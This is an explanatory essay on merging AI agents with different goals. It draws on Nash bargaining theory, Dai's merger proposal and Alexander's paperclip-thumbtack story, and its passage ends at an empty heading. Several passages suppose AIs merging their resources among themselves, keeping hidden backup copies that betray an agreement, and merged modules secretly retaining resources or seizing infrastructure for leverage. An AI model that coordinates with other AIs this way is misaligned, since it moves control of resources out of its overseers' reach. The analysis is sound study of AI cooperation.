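# Renegotiating a merger of AI agents after the original disagreement point is gone

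## What is a merger of AI agents, and what do the parties give up?

A merger of AI agents is a proposed arrangement in which two or more AI agents with different goals put their resources under a single agent, which pursues a compromise between those goals. The idea belongs to the theory of how advanced AI systems might cooperate, and it borrows most of its tools from the economics of bargaining. Nobody has carried out such a merger. It differs from model merging, in which engineers average the parameters of trained neural networks, because model merging involves no bargaining or concessions. Agents that merge could instead have traded, stayed apart or fought, and what each would have got by doing so determines how much weight its goal gets in the compromise.

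### The terms of a bargain

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For an AI that cares only about paperclips, the number could be the count of paperclips. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions under which such numbers exist: the agent can compare any two outcomes (it may be indifferent between them), and its preferences never run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

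Expected utility extends the idea to gambles. It is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, so a coin flip between 100 paperclips and none is worth 50 to the paperclip AI. Preferences between gambles also determine how far apart the numbers should be. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. A person's favourite, bananas, gets 1, and their least favourite, coconuts, gets 0. If that person is indifferent between a strawberry and a coin flip for a banana or a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. Starting from other fruit would stretch or shift the scale without changing any of the person's choices. This is a problem for mergers because two agents' utilities have no common scale until somebody picks one.

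Suppose two delivery agents share ten trucks and each wants as many as it can get. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which neither can gain without the other losing. Here it consists of every division that uses all ten trucks. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. If the agents would then block each other's routes, so that one manages five deliveries a day and the other three, the disagreement point is (5, 3). An outside option is what a party gets by quitting the negotiation, or the agreement, for good. An agent that could leave and earn the equivalent of four deliveries working for a stranger has an outside option worth four.

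### From a mailing list to a procedure

The proposal goes back to *trade or merge?*, a message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Dai first considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they spend money on bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but take on agency costs, which arise when an organisation's managers do not share its owners' interests.

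Dai argued that two AIs could have the savings without the lasting agency costs by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. He suggested that minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the rewriting. That process might stall when only two groups are left, since nobody would remain to act as the third party. By September, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) had also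 found cases in which two rational AIs would refuse to merge on these terms.

The idea then spread to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, whose entry on *values handshakes* reproduces a story by the writer Scott Alexander. In the story, an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. But war would waste resources, it might leave the winner too weak to resist somebody else, and the loser might destroy everything as it lost. So both AIs rewrite themselves into a child AI, agreed in advance, that converts the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander preferred this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because the child AI can put every resource to its best use, regardless of which side owned it before.

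The terms here depend on each party's odds of winning a war, regardless of fairness. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, acknowledges that those with more power get more of what they want in a compromise, whatever our intuitions about equal say.

Alexander assumed that the two AIs trust each other. A LessWrong commenter, writing under a June 2017 post on self-modification and game theory, tried to do without trust and proposed four steps:

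1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, by whatever means of communication they have.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
3. They transfer all their resources to it gradually.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues the combined goals.

On this account, neither side has to prove its good character, because the parties can arrange the steps so that any deviation helps the opponent. One sceptical reader pointed out that a simultaneous shutdown invites cheating. The proposer replied that AIs would devise something more secure than people can, but this only postpones the problem. In a later discussion, another sceptic asked how either AI could know that the other had no hidden backup copy that would betray the agreement.

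The parties give up their alternatives to merging during the third step. An AI that leaves after transferring nine tenths of what it had keeps only a tenth. If both transfer at the same rate, their relative strength can stay near 60 to 40 even as what either could achieve alone shrinks towards nothing. If one transfers more slowly, the balance of strength shifts in its favour partway through. After the fourth step, neither original AI exists, so neither can leave.

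### Why a weighted sum

Dai's weighted average is supported by a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 as a claim about what is good for a society. If every member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does the same, and the group prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one member prefers it and none objects, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument that needs very little mathematics. They compare two coin flips. In the first, heads satisfies both the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, and tails satisfies neither. In the second, heads satisfies only the paperclip AI, and tails satisfies only the thumbtack AI. Each AI has a 50 percent chance of being satisfied in either flip, so each is indifferent between them, and the group must be too. If satisfying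 neither AI is worth 0, then half the value of satisfying both equals half the value of satisfying one plus half the value of satisfying the other. The value of satisfying both is therefore the sum of the values of satisfying each one alone.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, put the result in a form that fits a merged agent. They consider an agent that acts for two principals, the parties whose interests it serves, and show that its plan lies on the Pareto frontier exactly when it maximises

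w₁ × E[U₁] + w₂ × E[U₂]

for some pair of weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Here E[U₁] and E[U₂] are the expected utilities of the two principals. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the compromise weights, and they have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network. If the principals share the same beliefs, the agent can apply the same pair for as long as it runs; Critch and Russell's main result is that differing beliefs upset this.

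*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the theorem does not determine which weights to choose. Each pair of weights corresponds to the point, or sometimes the stretch, of the frontier where the slope matches the weights, and the parties have to bargain over where on the frontier to end up.

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do not generally give the two AIs 60% and 40% of the universe. Suppose that paperclips and thumbtacks take the same resources to make, and that each AI's utility equals the share of resources spent on its product. A unit of resources then adds 0.6 to the weighted total if spent on paperclips and 0.4 if spent on thumbtacks, so the merged agent makes only paperclips. If each AI's utility is instead the logarithm of its share, so that the first few units matter most, the merged agent maximizes the total by spending exactly 60% of resources on paperclips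 and 40% on thumbtacks. Alexander's mix therefore depends on the shape of the utility functions as well as on the weights. One remedy raised on LessWrong is to bargain over a lottery that picks the weights, which gives each side an agreed chance of getting its way.

### What survives, and how a deal could reopen

Whether anybody could reopen the compromise depends on who is left afterwards, and the word "merger" covers quite different situations.

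In a full fusion, no original party survives, and no part of the merged agent can act separately on behalf of one. Dai's third AI is a full fusion once both originals have shut down. In a partial fusion, parts with the original goals survive inside the merged agent and still control something. The thumbtack AI might survive as a planning module that runs half the factories. In an absorption, one original party survives, holds all the resources and has promised to serve the other's goal. If the paperclip AI takes everything and promises to keep making thumbtacks, only that promise protects the thumbtack goal.

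Some proposals are hard to classify as full or partial fusions. In the LessWrong post *Gains from trade*, two agents put their utility functions on a common scale, add them together, and both keep running to maximise the sum. If each has truly replaced its old goal, no agent is left with the old goals, and for the purpose of reopening the deal this is a full fusion running on two machines. If the old goals persist underneath, the fusion is partial. An outsider may be unable to tell which has happened, and the sceptic's hidden backup raises the same doubt about any fusion that looks complete.

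Reopening a deal can also mean either renegotiation by consent or redistribution under threat. Renegotiation by consent is a change of terms that every party accepts because none is worse off. For example, the merger terms might reserve one moon's ore for paperclips and another's for thumbtacks, and a later survey might find that each kind of ore suits the other product better. Swapping the moons would then produce more of both. Redistribution under threat is a change that one party accepts only because another can impose something worse, as when the thumbtack module controls the power supply and will cut it off unless half the output goes to thumbtacks.

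A merged agent that is already on the Pareto frontier has no swaps left, like the moon swap, that would benefit both goals. Making more thumbtacks would mean making fewer paperclips, so unless someone learns something new, only a threat could change the terms.

### Agents with no utility function to merge

All this assumes that the agents have utility functions, and it is not obvious that today's AI systems do. Most of them are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, and their developers never write down a list of what the model values. Critics on LessWrong raised this objection to Dai. One argued that even an AI that behaved like a perfect maximiser might hold its goals in a neural network in a form that is very hard to make explicit.

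Dai replied that two AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and optimise a weighted average of the outputs, though he granted that they would probably have to examine those parts to choose the weights. He also expected self-improving AIs to end up with explicit values, which are harder to corrupt and make coordination easier. His most general reply was that agents without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise between their own. He suggested that the nearest human equivalent may be having and raising children together, and thought that building successors would take AIs far fewer resources and be more effective.

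Some evidence shows how close current models come to having utilities. Mazeika and colleagues made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit improved as models grew, and the largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1 percent of the time. Three papers from 2026 complicate this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted rankings to seven recent models and predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average, but reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* tested whether a model's preference rose in step as outcomes varied by degrees, and found current models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models made sensible choices about economic content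 but often treated identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed.

A utility function of this sort summarises a model's choices, and is far from being something that two agents could extract and add together. For anything resembling current systems, Dai's jointly built successor seems more plausible, though the deal would be vaguer. If the successor learns its compromise through training, nobody can simply read off that paperclips have a weight of 0.6, and a dispute over whether the terms have drifted would be hard to settle.

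### The alternative that disappears

Even with explicit weights, a puzzle remains because the merger removes the alternatives that the terms were based on. In Alexander's story, paperclips got 60 percent because the paperclip AI would probably have won a war. After the merger, nobody can fight that war, because the weapons belong to the merged agent and the AIs that would have commanded them are gone.

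Suppose that a surviving thumbtack module now demands a larger share. The old odds no longer describe what happens if the talks fail. The parties would instead get the new fallback, which is the outcome if parts of a merged agent fail to agree after the merger. This may look nothing like the old war. For example, the side that would have lost in open space may now run the power supply. In a full fusion, no such module exists to make the demand, so it is unclear who could raise the matter or what still holds the figure at 60.

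## How do outside options set the terms of the compromise?

John Nash worked out the standard theory of how the alternatives to a deal shape its terms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had left open how two parties would divide the gains from cooperating. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) argued that rational parties should expect one particular division, which depends only on the disagreement point and the pairs of utilities the parties could reach together.

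### Four axioms and a product

Nash's 1950 paper leaves out the offers and counteroffers. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proved that only one outcome meets them all. Textbooks usually list four:

1. The parties never settle for an outcome if another available outcome would make both better off.
2. Restating one party's utilities on a different scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the deal.
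3. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same. Nash described this as equal bargaining skill.
4. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal. If two AIs would pick a 70:30 split when every split is possible, they still pick it after somebody rules out all splits more lopsided than 90:10.

The outcome that meets all four is the one that maximises

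(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

where uA and uB are the utilities that parties A and B get from the deal, and (dA, dB) is the disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal, and neither gain may be negative. Economists call this outcome the Nash bargaining solution.

Multiplying the gains avoids the need for a common scale for the two agents' utilities. If A's utilities all become 100 times larger, every product also becomes 100 times larger, so the same outcome still ranks first. Adding the gains would not work, because A's larger numbers would give its gains more weight in the total.

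### A worked example

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are negotiating a merger, and each AI's utility is the square root of the share of resources that the merged agent spends on that AI's goal. A quarter of the resources is then worth 0.5 to either AI, and all of the resources are worth 1. Because the two shares add up to 1, every efficient deal satisfies uA² + uB² = 1, so the Pareto frontier is a quarter circle.

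If A and B fail to agree, they fight. A would win, but the fight would destroy 64% of the resources. A would keep the other 36%, which is worth 0.6 to it, and B would have nothing. The disagreement point is therefore (0.6, 0).

The Nash bargaining solution maximises (uA − 0.6) × uB along the quarter circle. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2uA² − 0.6uA − 1 = 0, so uA is about 0.873 and uB is about 0.488. Squaring these utilities gives the shares of resources, 76% for A and 24% for B. The product of the gains is then about 0.133, compared with 0.12 for a 64:36 split. B would lose the fight completely, but it still gets almost a quarter of the resources because A needs B's agreement to save what the fight would destroy.

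Nash's proof also shows which compromise weights the merged agent needs. He rescaled the utilities so that each party's gain at the solution equals 1. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with the solution by lottery and get a product larger than 1, but 1 is already the maximum. On this scale, the outcome with the largest product also has the largest sum.

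Rescaling A's gain to 1 means dividing it by 0.273, which is 0.873 minus 0.6. B's gain is divided by 0.488. The compromise weights are therefore proportional to 1/(uA − dA) and 1/(uB − dB), or about 3.67 and 2.05. Scaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.64 and 0.36. (The fight also divides resources into 64% and 36%, but this is a coincidence.) A merged agent that maximises 0.64uA + 0.36uB along the quarter circle chooses the point where the ratio of uA to uB is 0.64 to 0.36, which is again (0.873, 0.488).

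An example from Nash shows how such weights determine who gets each object. Bill and Jack own nine things, have no money, and value the things differently. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the ratio of Bill's weight to Jack's is 5 to 12. A merged agent with these weights would give Jack the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, because 5 × 2 is less than 12 × 1. It would give Bill the knife, which is worth 6 to him and 2 to Jack, because 5 × 6 is more than 12 × 2.

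### The same frontier without the fight

Now suppose that A and B bargain again over the same resources with the same utility functions, but with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The product uA × uB is largest when uA and uB are equal, at about 0.707 each. A and B each get half the resources, and the compromise weights are equal.

A's share has dropped from 76% to 50% only because the alternative to a deal has changed; the resources and preferences are the same. A therefore has good reason to want the original weights kept after the merger, and B, if any part of it survives, has reason to want them recalculated. The true fallback after a merger may not be (0, 0), and it could favour either side.

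This result does not depend on accepting all of Nash's axioms. The fourth is the most disputed, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With the fight as the disagreement point, A could gain at most 0.4 and B at most 0.8. Giving each about 64% of its maximum leaves A with 74% of the resources, compared with 76% under Nash's solution. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the split is again 50:50.

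A weighted version of Nash's solution drops the assumption of equal skill. It maximises

(uA − dA)^α × (uB − dB)^(1 − α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures A's bargaining power. At one half this is the ordinary solution. One source of bargaining power is patience, as Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains: a buyer who desperately needs a house today will accept almost any price, and a seller who knows this can take nearly all the gains.

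A's bargaining power, α, affects the compromise weights but is not itself one of them. On the quarter circle with a disagreement point of (0, 0), A's share of resources is exactly α, so a bargaining power of 0.76 would have got A its 76% even if it had no ability to win a fight. The merged agent would have weights of 0.64 and 0.36 either way, so nobody could tell from the weights alone whether they came from A's prospects in a fight or from its patience in bargaining. A party that wanted to reopen the deal because the reason for A's larger share had gone would need a record of the original bargain to make its case.

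### Choosing what to threaten

Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, so it does not quite fit a fight. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties that can threaten each other.

The extended model has two stages. Each party first chooses a threat, the action it will take if the talks fail. They then bargain, with the payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point. Both parties can work out which deal will follow from each pair of threats, so each chooses its threat for the effect on the deal.

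Suppose that A and B could also go their separate ways in peace if the talks failed. They would duplicate each other's work, and A would end up with the equivalent of 49% of the resources and B with 25%. This makes the disagreement point (0.7, 0.5), and A's share of the merger comes to about 62%. If A can commit itself to fighting instead, the disagreement point moves to (0.6, 0) and A's share rises to 76%. The fight would leave A worse off than a peaceful separation, since it would get 0.6 instead of 0.7. But it would cost B far more, and that is what improves A's terms. (The example assumes that B has no useful threat of its own.)

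A's threat to fight affects the terms only if A cannot back out of it. If talks failed, A would rather separate peacefully than fight, so B can ignore the threat if it knows A will still be free to choose. Nash therefore assumed that a party must carry out its threat if talks fail. He also assumed that the parties can enforce whatever they agree. An AI that could show B its code might be able to commit itself in this way. If it could not, the terms would depend on what each party would get by separating peacefully.

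### When an outside option does not count

So far the fight has served as the disagreement point. It might instead be only an outside option, and economists have found that in that case it can have no effect on the terms of the compromise.

The argument uses a model of haggling in which two parties take turns making offers, and each can refuse and make a counteroffer. Suppose A and B are equally patient and get nothing until they agree. Endless haggling is then worth zero to both, and if offers follow each other quickly, they settle close to a 50:50 split, worth 0.707 to each. Now suppose A can quit at any time and fight, which is worth 0.6 to it. A may threaten to quit unless it gets more than half, but B has no reason to believe the threat, because A would be giving up 0.707 to get 0.6, so the split stays close to 50:50.

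If A could keep 64% of the resources by fighting, its outside option would be worth 0.8. B would have to offer A that much to prevent it from leaving, but no more, because A has no better alternative. A would then get 64% of the resources, and B would get everything the fight would have destroyed.

Economists call this the outside option principle. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) states that an outside option alters the usual division "only when it is binding". The table compares the two ways of treating A's ability to fight, assuming as before that B would be left with nothing.

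| Resources A would keep in a fight | A's share if the fight is the disagreement point | A's share if the fight is only an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 36% | 76% | 50% |
| 64% | 87% | 64% |
| 81% | 94% | 81% |

The choice between the two columns depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the haggling model, one in which the parties dislike delay and one in which every further round brings a risk that the talks will break down. As the delay or the risk in each round becomes very small, both versions lead to the Nash bargaining solution, but with different disagreement points. The disagreement point is what the parties get while they go on disagreeing in the first version, and what they get after a breakdown in the second.

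Muthoo's example of a house sale shows how a risk that talks will break down affects the price differently from an option to walk away. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they settle at £60,000 and gain £10,000 each. Suppose that the housing market might suddenly pick up while they talk, in which case Aruna would gain £3,000 by selling to somebody else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying another house. Because this could happen at any moment whether they want it or not, those sums become the disagreement point. They split the remaining £10,000 equally, which puts the price at £58,000. But if £3,000 and £7,000 were what each could get by choosing to walk away, neither would give up a gain of £10,000 to do so, and the price would stay at £60,000.

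What a party gets during the talks also matters. Muthoo calls this an inside option. For a married couple, the outside options are what they would get from divorce, and the inside options are what they get from staying married without much cooperation. In the merger, A might be able to run its own factories during the talks. If this were worth 0.6 to A, and B could produce nothing in the meantime, the disagreement point would be (0.6, 0) and A would get 76% without making any threats.

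In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against the common practice of treating outside options as the disagreement point. If two people are dividing £10 and one of them can leave with £4, the common practice gives that person £7 (the £4 plus half of the remaining £6), whereas the outside option principle gives each person £5. The outside option principle predicted the outcomes better. However, the subjects were people bargaining under rules the experimenters set, whereas two AIs might not agree on whether a war between them would be a choice or an accident.

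### Outside options that are themselves bargains

The principle is less secure if the outside option is another negotiation. For example, A might be able to leave B and merge with a third AI, but what A would get from that merger depends on talks that have not happened yet.

Abreu and Manea study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Say one buyer values the item at 10 and the other at 8. If the seller could bargain only with the first buyer, it could expect a price of 5. Under the outside option principle, the price is 8, because the seller can always turn to the second buyer. The price is in fact 8 if everyone behaves the same way in every round, regardless of what came before. But when the parties are very patient and may react to the history of the talks, any price from 5 to 10 can occur in equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own strategy.

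The low prices arise when the seller, after failing to agree with one buyer, almost always goes back to that same buyer. The buyers then hardly compete, so the seller gains little from having two. The high prices arise when the first buyer expects a refusal to be followed by a long delay, during which the seller negotiates with the second buyer without reaching a deal. The first buyer pays more to avoid the wait. When Abreu and Manea rule out extreme versions of both patterns, the price returns to 8. They find both restrictions plausible but see no need to insist on them.

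When an AI has several possible merger partners, a list of them may overstate or understate its bargaining power. The terms it gets would depend partly on what everyone expects to happen after a round of talks fails, and those expectations would be even harder to reconstruct after the merger than the odds of a fight.

### What this means for losing the alternative

In the running example, if the fight was the disagreement point, A got 76% because of it and would get 50% in a new bargain without it. If the fight was only an outside option worth 0.6, it never affected the terms, which were 50:50 from the start. The merger could then destroy A's ability to fight without giving B any new argument. If the outside option was worth 0.8, A got 64% and could lose 14 percentage points by falling to 50%.

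Scott Alexander's story about the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI leaves open whether war is the disagreement point or only an outside option. Suppose each AI's utility equals its share of the universe, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything. With a 60% chance of winning, the paperclip AI can expect 54% of the universe from a war, and the thumbtack AI can expect 36%. If war is the disagreement point, they divide the saved tenth equally and end up at 59:41, close to Alexander's 60:40. If war is only an outside option, the split is 54:46. If the war would destroy more than a sixth of everything, the paperclip AI's expected share from war falls below half, and the outside option principle gives a 50:50 split even though the paperclip AI is stronger.

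### Compromise between value systems

Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied Nash's solution to a compromise between moral outlooks. In his example, two factions race to build the first artificial general intelligence, whose owner could impose their values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce wild animal suffering, even if that means removing most habitats. Each faction rates outright victory at 100 and defeat at 0.

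With equal odds, each side can expect 50 from the race. Tomasik suggests a compromise could be worth 60 to each. The animal welfarists might remove mainly the creatures the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals do not need, and keep the big animals and some of everything else.

He then assumed that the deep ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, which makes the disagreement point 80 for them and 20 for the animal welfarists. On an illustrative frontier he chose, the Nash bargaining solution gives the deep ecologists about 88 and the animal welfarists about 34. With a disagreement point of zero for both, they would get about 67 and 58 respectively, so the deep ecologists gain about 20 points from their better odds of winning.

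Tomasik uses the odds of winning as the disagreement point, which suits his story because the race continues while the factions talk. Either side might win at any moment and lose interest in a deal. Similarly, the housing market might pick up while Aruna and Mohan are haggling. A war that one side would have to start deliberately is closer to an outside option.

He also points out that the odds of winning a fight are not the only source of leverage. If a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, we would expect it to get two thirds of the resources. But suppose somebody finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples. The staple maximiser can then offer to include some paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources, and both sides can gain. The new design changes the frontier without changing the odds of winning a fight.

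With three or more factions, it is harder to derive a single answer from the theory. Some factions might do better by leaving together and making their own compromise, so a deal has to satisfy groups of factions as well as each faction individually. Tomasik cites work by the game theorist Sergiu Hart that compares three ways of extending the solution to such cases. Each uses different axioms and can produce a different division.

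## After the merger, who could reopen the deal, and with what threat?

A party can reopen a merger deal against another's wishes only if it has a goal of its own, controls something, and can use that control to leave the other side worse off than if it gave in. A thumbtack module that can only send advice to a central planner may want better terms, but the planner can ignore it. A module that controls a warehouse nobody needs can't use it as a threat. A program that runs the whole power supply but has no preference about what the electricity is for has no reason to seek new terms.

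How much of this remains depends on how complete the merger was. For example, the two AIs from the earlier calculations, A and B, each have a utility equal to the square root of the share of resources spent on their own goal. Before merging, A could have won a fight that destroyed 64% of the resources, which made the disagreement point (0.6, 0). They agreed on 76% for A and 24% for B, giving them utilities of 0.873 and 0.488, and gave the merged agent compromise weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

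### Full fusion: nobody left to ask

After a full fusion, only the merged agent is left who could reopen the deal, and it judges every outcome by the weighted sum 0.64uA + 0.36uB. The agreed division scores about 0.73. An equal division scores 0.71, and a division that swaps the shares, so that B's goal gets 76%, scores 0.63. Because the frontier is curved, every other division scores lower than the agreed one, so the merged agent has no reason to propose a change.

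It makes no difference if the merged agent notices that the fight is no longer possible. The reason lies in a result that John Harsanyi published in 1959 and that de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, restates. An outcome is the Nash bargaining solution exactly when some pair of positive weights makes both of these true:

- No feasible outcome has a larger weighted sum of utilities.
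- Each party's gain over the disagreement point, multiplied by its weight, is the same.

A and B needed both conditions to work out their weights. Once the weights are set, the merged agent decides what to do using only the weighted sum, which does not include the disagreement point.

Even if both sides were still around, they could not reopen the deal by mutual consent, because it is already on the Pareto frontier. If the merged agent finds a swap that helps both goals, it can make it without consulting anybody.

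This argument works only if the frontier is curved. Suppose each AI's utility equals its share of the resources. The fight is then worth 0.36 to A and nothing to B. They split equally what the fight would have destroyed, so A ends up with 68%. The compromise weights are equal, but a merged agent with equal weights gets the same total from every division, including one that gives A everything. Nobody could reopen such a deal, but the merged agent's goal would give it no reason to keep the 68:32 split, so A and B would have to write that split into the goal.

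In an absorption, the surviving agent has its own goal and controls everything, so it could break its word without needing to threaten anyone.

### Partial fusion: what the surviving parts fall back on

Suppose the merged agent still contains one part with A's goal and one with B's, and needs both to cooperate. If B's part demands new terms, what it can get depends on the new fallback, which could take several forms.

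The current deal might stay in force until the parts agree on something else. The fallback is then (0.873, 0.488), which is already on the frontier, so the terms remain at 76:24.

Each part might instead be able to stop the merged agent from acting, for example because each holds one of two keys that the agent needs. The fallback is then (0, 0), which leads to the same 50:50 split as bargaining without the fight, even though B's part is no stronger than A's.

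B's part could do better still if the merger had put it in charge of the infrastructure. Suppose it could shut out A's factories and run 36% of the resources by itself. The fallback is then (0, 0.6), and B's goal gets 76%. This fallback is the mirror image of the original fight, which B would have lost completely.

The old terms would return if a deadlock restored both original parties exactly as they were, because the fallback would again be (0.6, 0). Restarting the two programs from backup would not be enough, because A's strength came from what it owned, and the merged agent may have already dismantled A's weapons.

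A deadlock might also slow everything down evenly. Suppose it left three quarters of the resources serving each goal idle. With square-root utilities, this would halve each goal's utility, making the fallback (0.436, 0.244). Even though both goals would be slowed equally, A's share would fall to 59% in a new bargain.

These figures assume that the fallback is in effect while the parts negotiate. If the current deal stays in effect instead, a part would have to abandon it to carry out its threat. The fallback is then only an outside option, and it affects the bargaining only if it is better for that part than the current deal.

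| What a deadlock would lead to | New fallback | A's share if this happens during the talks | A's share if the current deal runs during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current deal continues | (0.873, 0.488) | 76% | 76% |
| Everything stops | (0, 0) | 50% | 76% |
| B's part runs 36% of the resources alone | (0, 0.6) | 24% | 64% |
| The original parties return as they were | (0.6, 0) | 76% | 76% |
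| Three quarters of each goal's resources stand idle | (0.436, 0.244) | 59% | 76% |

If the current deal runs during the talks, B's part can't credibly threaten to stop everything, because its own payoff would fall from 0.488 to zero. It can credibly threaten to run the infrastructure alone, since that would raise its payoff to 0.6. But A's part only has to match that 0.6, which takes 36% of the resources and leaves 64% for A's goal. A part that could commit in advance to carrying out a threat would escape this limit, as A did when it committed itself to fighting.

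The outcome also depends on who is bargaining. Suppose that only B's part survives and it bargains with the merged agent, which still pursues the 64:36 compromise. If either can stop everything, A's goal gets only about 26% of the resources, compared with 50% in the earlier case. The merged agent already cares somewhat about B's goal, so it loses less by conceding than a part devoted to A would. An AI that suspects its partner of leaving a part behind therefore has good reason to do the same, and two AIs that would both prefer a full fusion could end up with a partial one.

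Sometimes nobody will have specified what happens in a deadlock. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers two roommates in the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree about cleaning and music, neither can move out, so they will go on living together in some way nobody can specify beforehand. Vartiainen adapts Nash's axioms to select an agreement and a reference point at the same time. The only rule that satisfies the adapted axioms picks the pair that gives the largest product of the two parties' gains from the reference point to the agreement.

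For A and B, this rule puts the reference point at (0, 0) and splits the resources equally. A's strength before the merger has no effect, because the calculation uses only what is feasible now. The rule is doubtful as a forecast, since people who cannot agree on house rules seldom stop running the household altogether. It is more convincing as a standard for an arbitrator who has no record of the situation before the merger.

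### Which fallbacks leave the deal alone

Two of the fallbacks in the table leave A's share at 76% even if they take effect during the talks. Harsanyi's result shows what they have in common. The agreed division still has the largest weighted sum, because the merger changed neither the frontier nor the weights. The deal therefore survives a new fallback (dA, dB) if the weighted gains are still equal:

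0.64 × (0.873 − dA) = 0.36 × (0.488 − dB)

On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the fallbacks that leave the terms unchanged form a straight line from the old fight at (0.6, 0) to the agreed point at (0.873, 0.488). The line rises as steeply as the frontier falls at the agreed point. A fallback to the right of the line shifts the terms towards A, and one to the left shifts them towards B.

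For the old terms to hold, both goals must lose the same amount in a deadlock, measured with the compromise weights. B's utility has the smaller weight, so B must lose about 1.8 times as much utility as A. The even slowdown fails this test because A would lose 0.436 and B only 0.244. B's part would lose less in a deadlock than the old terms require, so it can hold out for more.

If the new fallback is any mix of the old disagreement point and the agreed outcome, the deal stays the same. Peters and van Damme (1991) used this property as the main axiom in a new derivation of Nash's solution, in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*. De Clippel later showed that only one further axiom is needed, which is that each party must do at least as well as it would if a fair lottery decided who dictated the terms.

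This suggests how A and B could protect their deal. They could agree that if they deadlock, the current terms stay in force with a probability of 90%. In the other 10% of cases, they would imitate the fight without having it, by spending 36% of the resources on A's goal and leaving the rest idle. The expected payoffs would then lie on the line.

Unless someone designs the merger to have a safe fallback, it would have one only by coincidence, because the safe fallbacks form a thin line across a region of possible ones. The builders will put the power supply, the data and the factories wherever they work best, which was the point of merging. Those choices determine what each part could do in a deadlock, and they have nothing to do with A's old chances in a fight.

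The surviving parts would also try to shift the fallback in their own favor. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) examines the best-known bargaining solutions and finds that a party gets more if its own fallback improves while everybody else's stays the same. If a deadlock would otherwise stop everything, and B's part has secretly kept enough to run just 4% of the resources by itself, B's share rises from 50% to 58%. Each part could end up spending effort on making itself indispensable, which is the kind of waste the merger was supposed to end.

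A near miss does less damage if deadlocks are mild. Suppose the fallback in a deadlock guarantees A's goal at least 0.85 and B's goal at least 0.45. Neither part will accept less than this, so A's share has to stay between 72% and 80%, whichever theory of bargaining is right.

Goals that fit together well also make the terms harder to shift. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of people who value only bliss and others who value mainly wisdom. The two groups might agree to create a society of beings with plenty of both. If one design comes close to satisfying both sides completely, the frontier has a sharp corner at that design. Many different pairs of weights select that same outcome, so the line of fallbacks that leave it unchanged widens into a wedge. If the design satisfies both sides completely, no fallback could change the outcome, because neither side has anything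 left to gain.

### Keeping the last agreement in force

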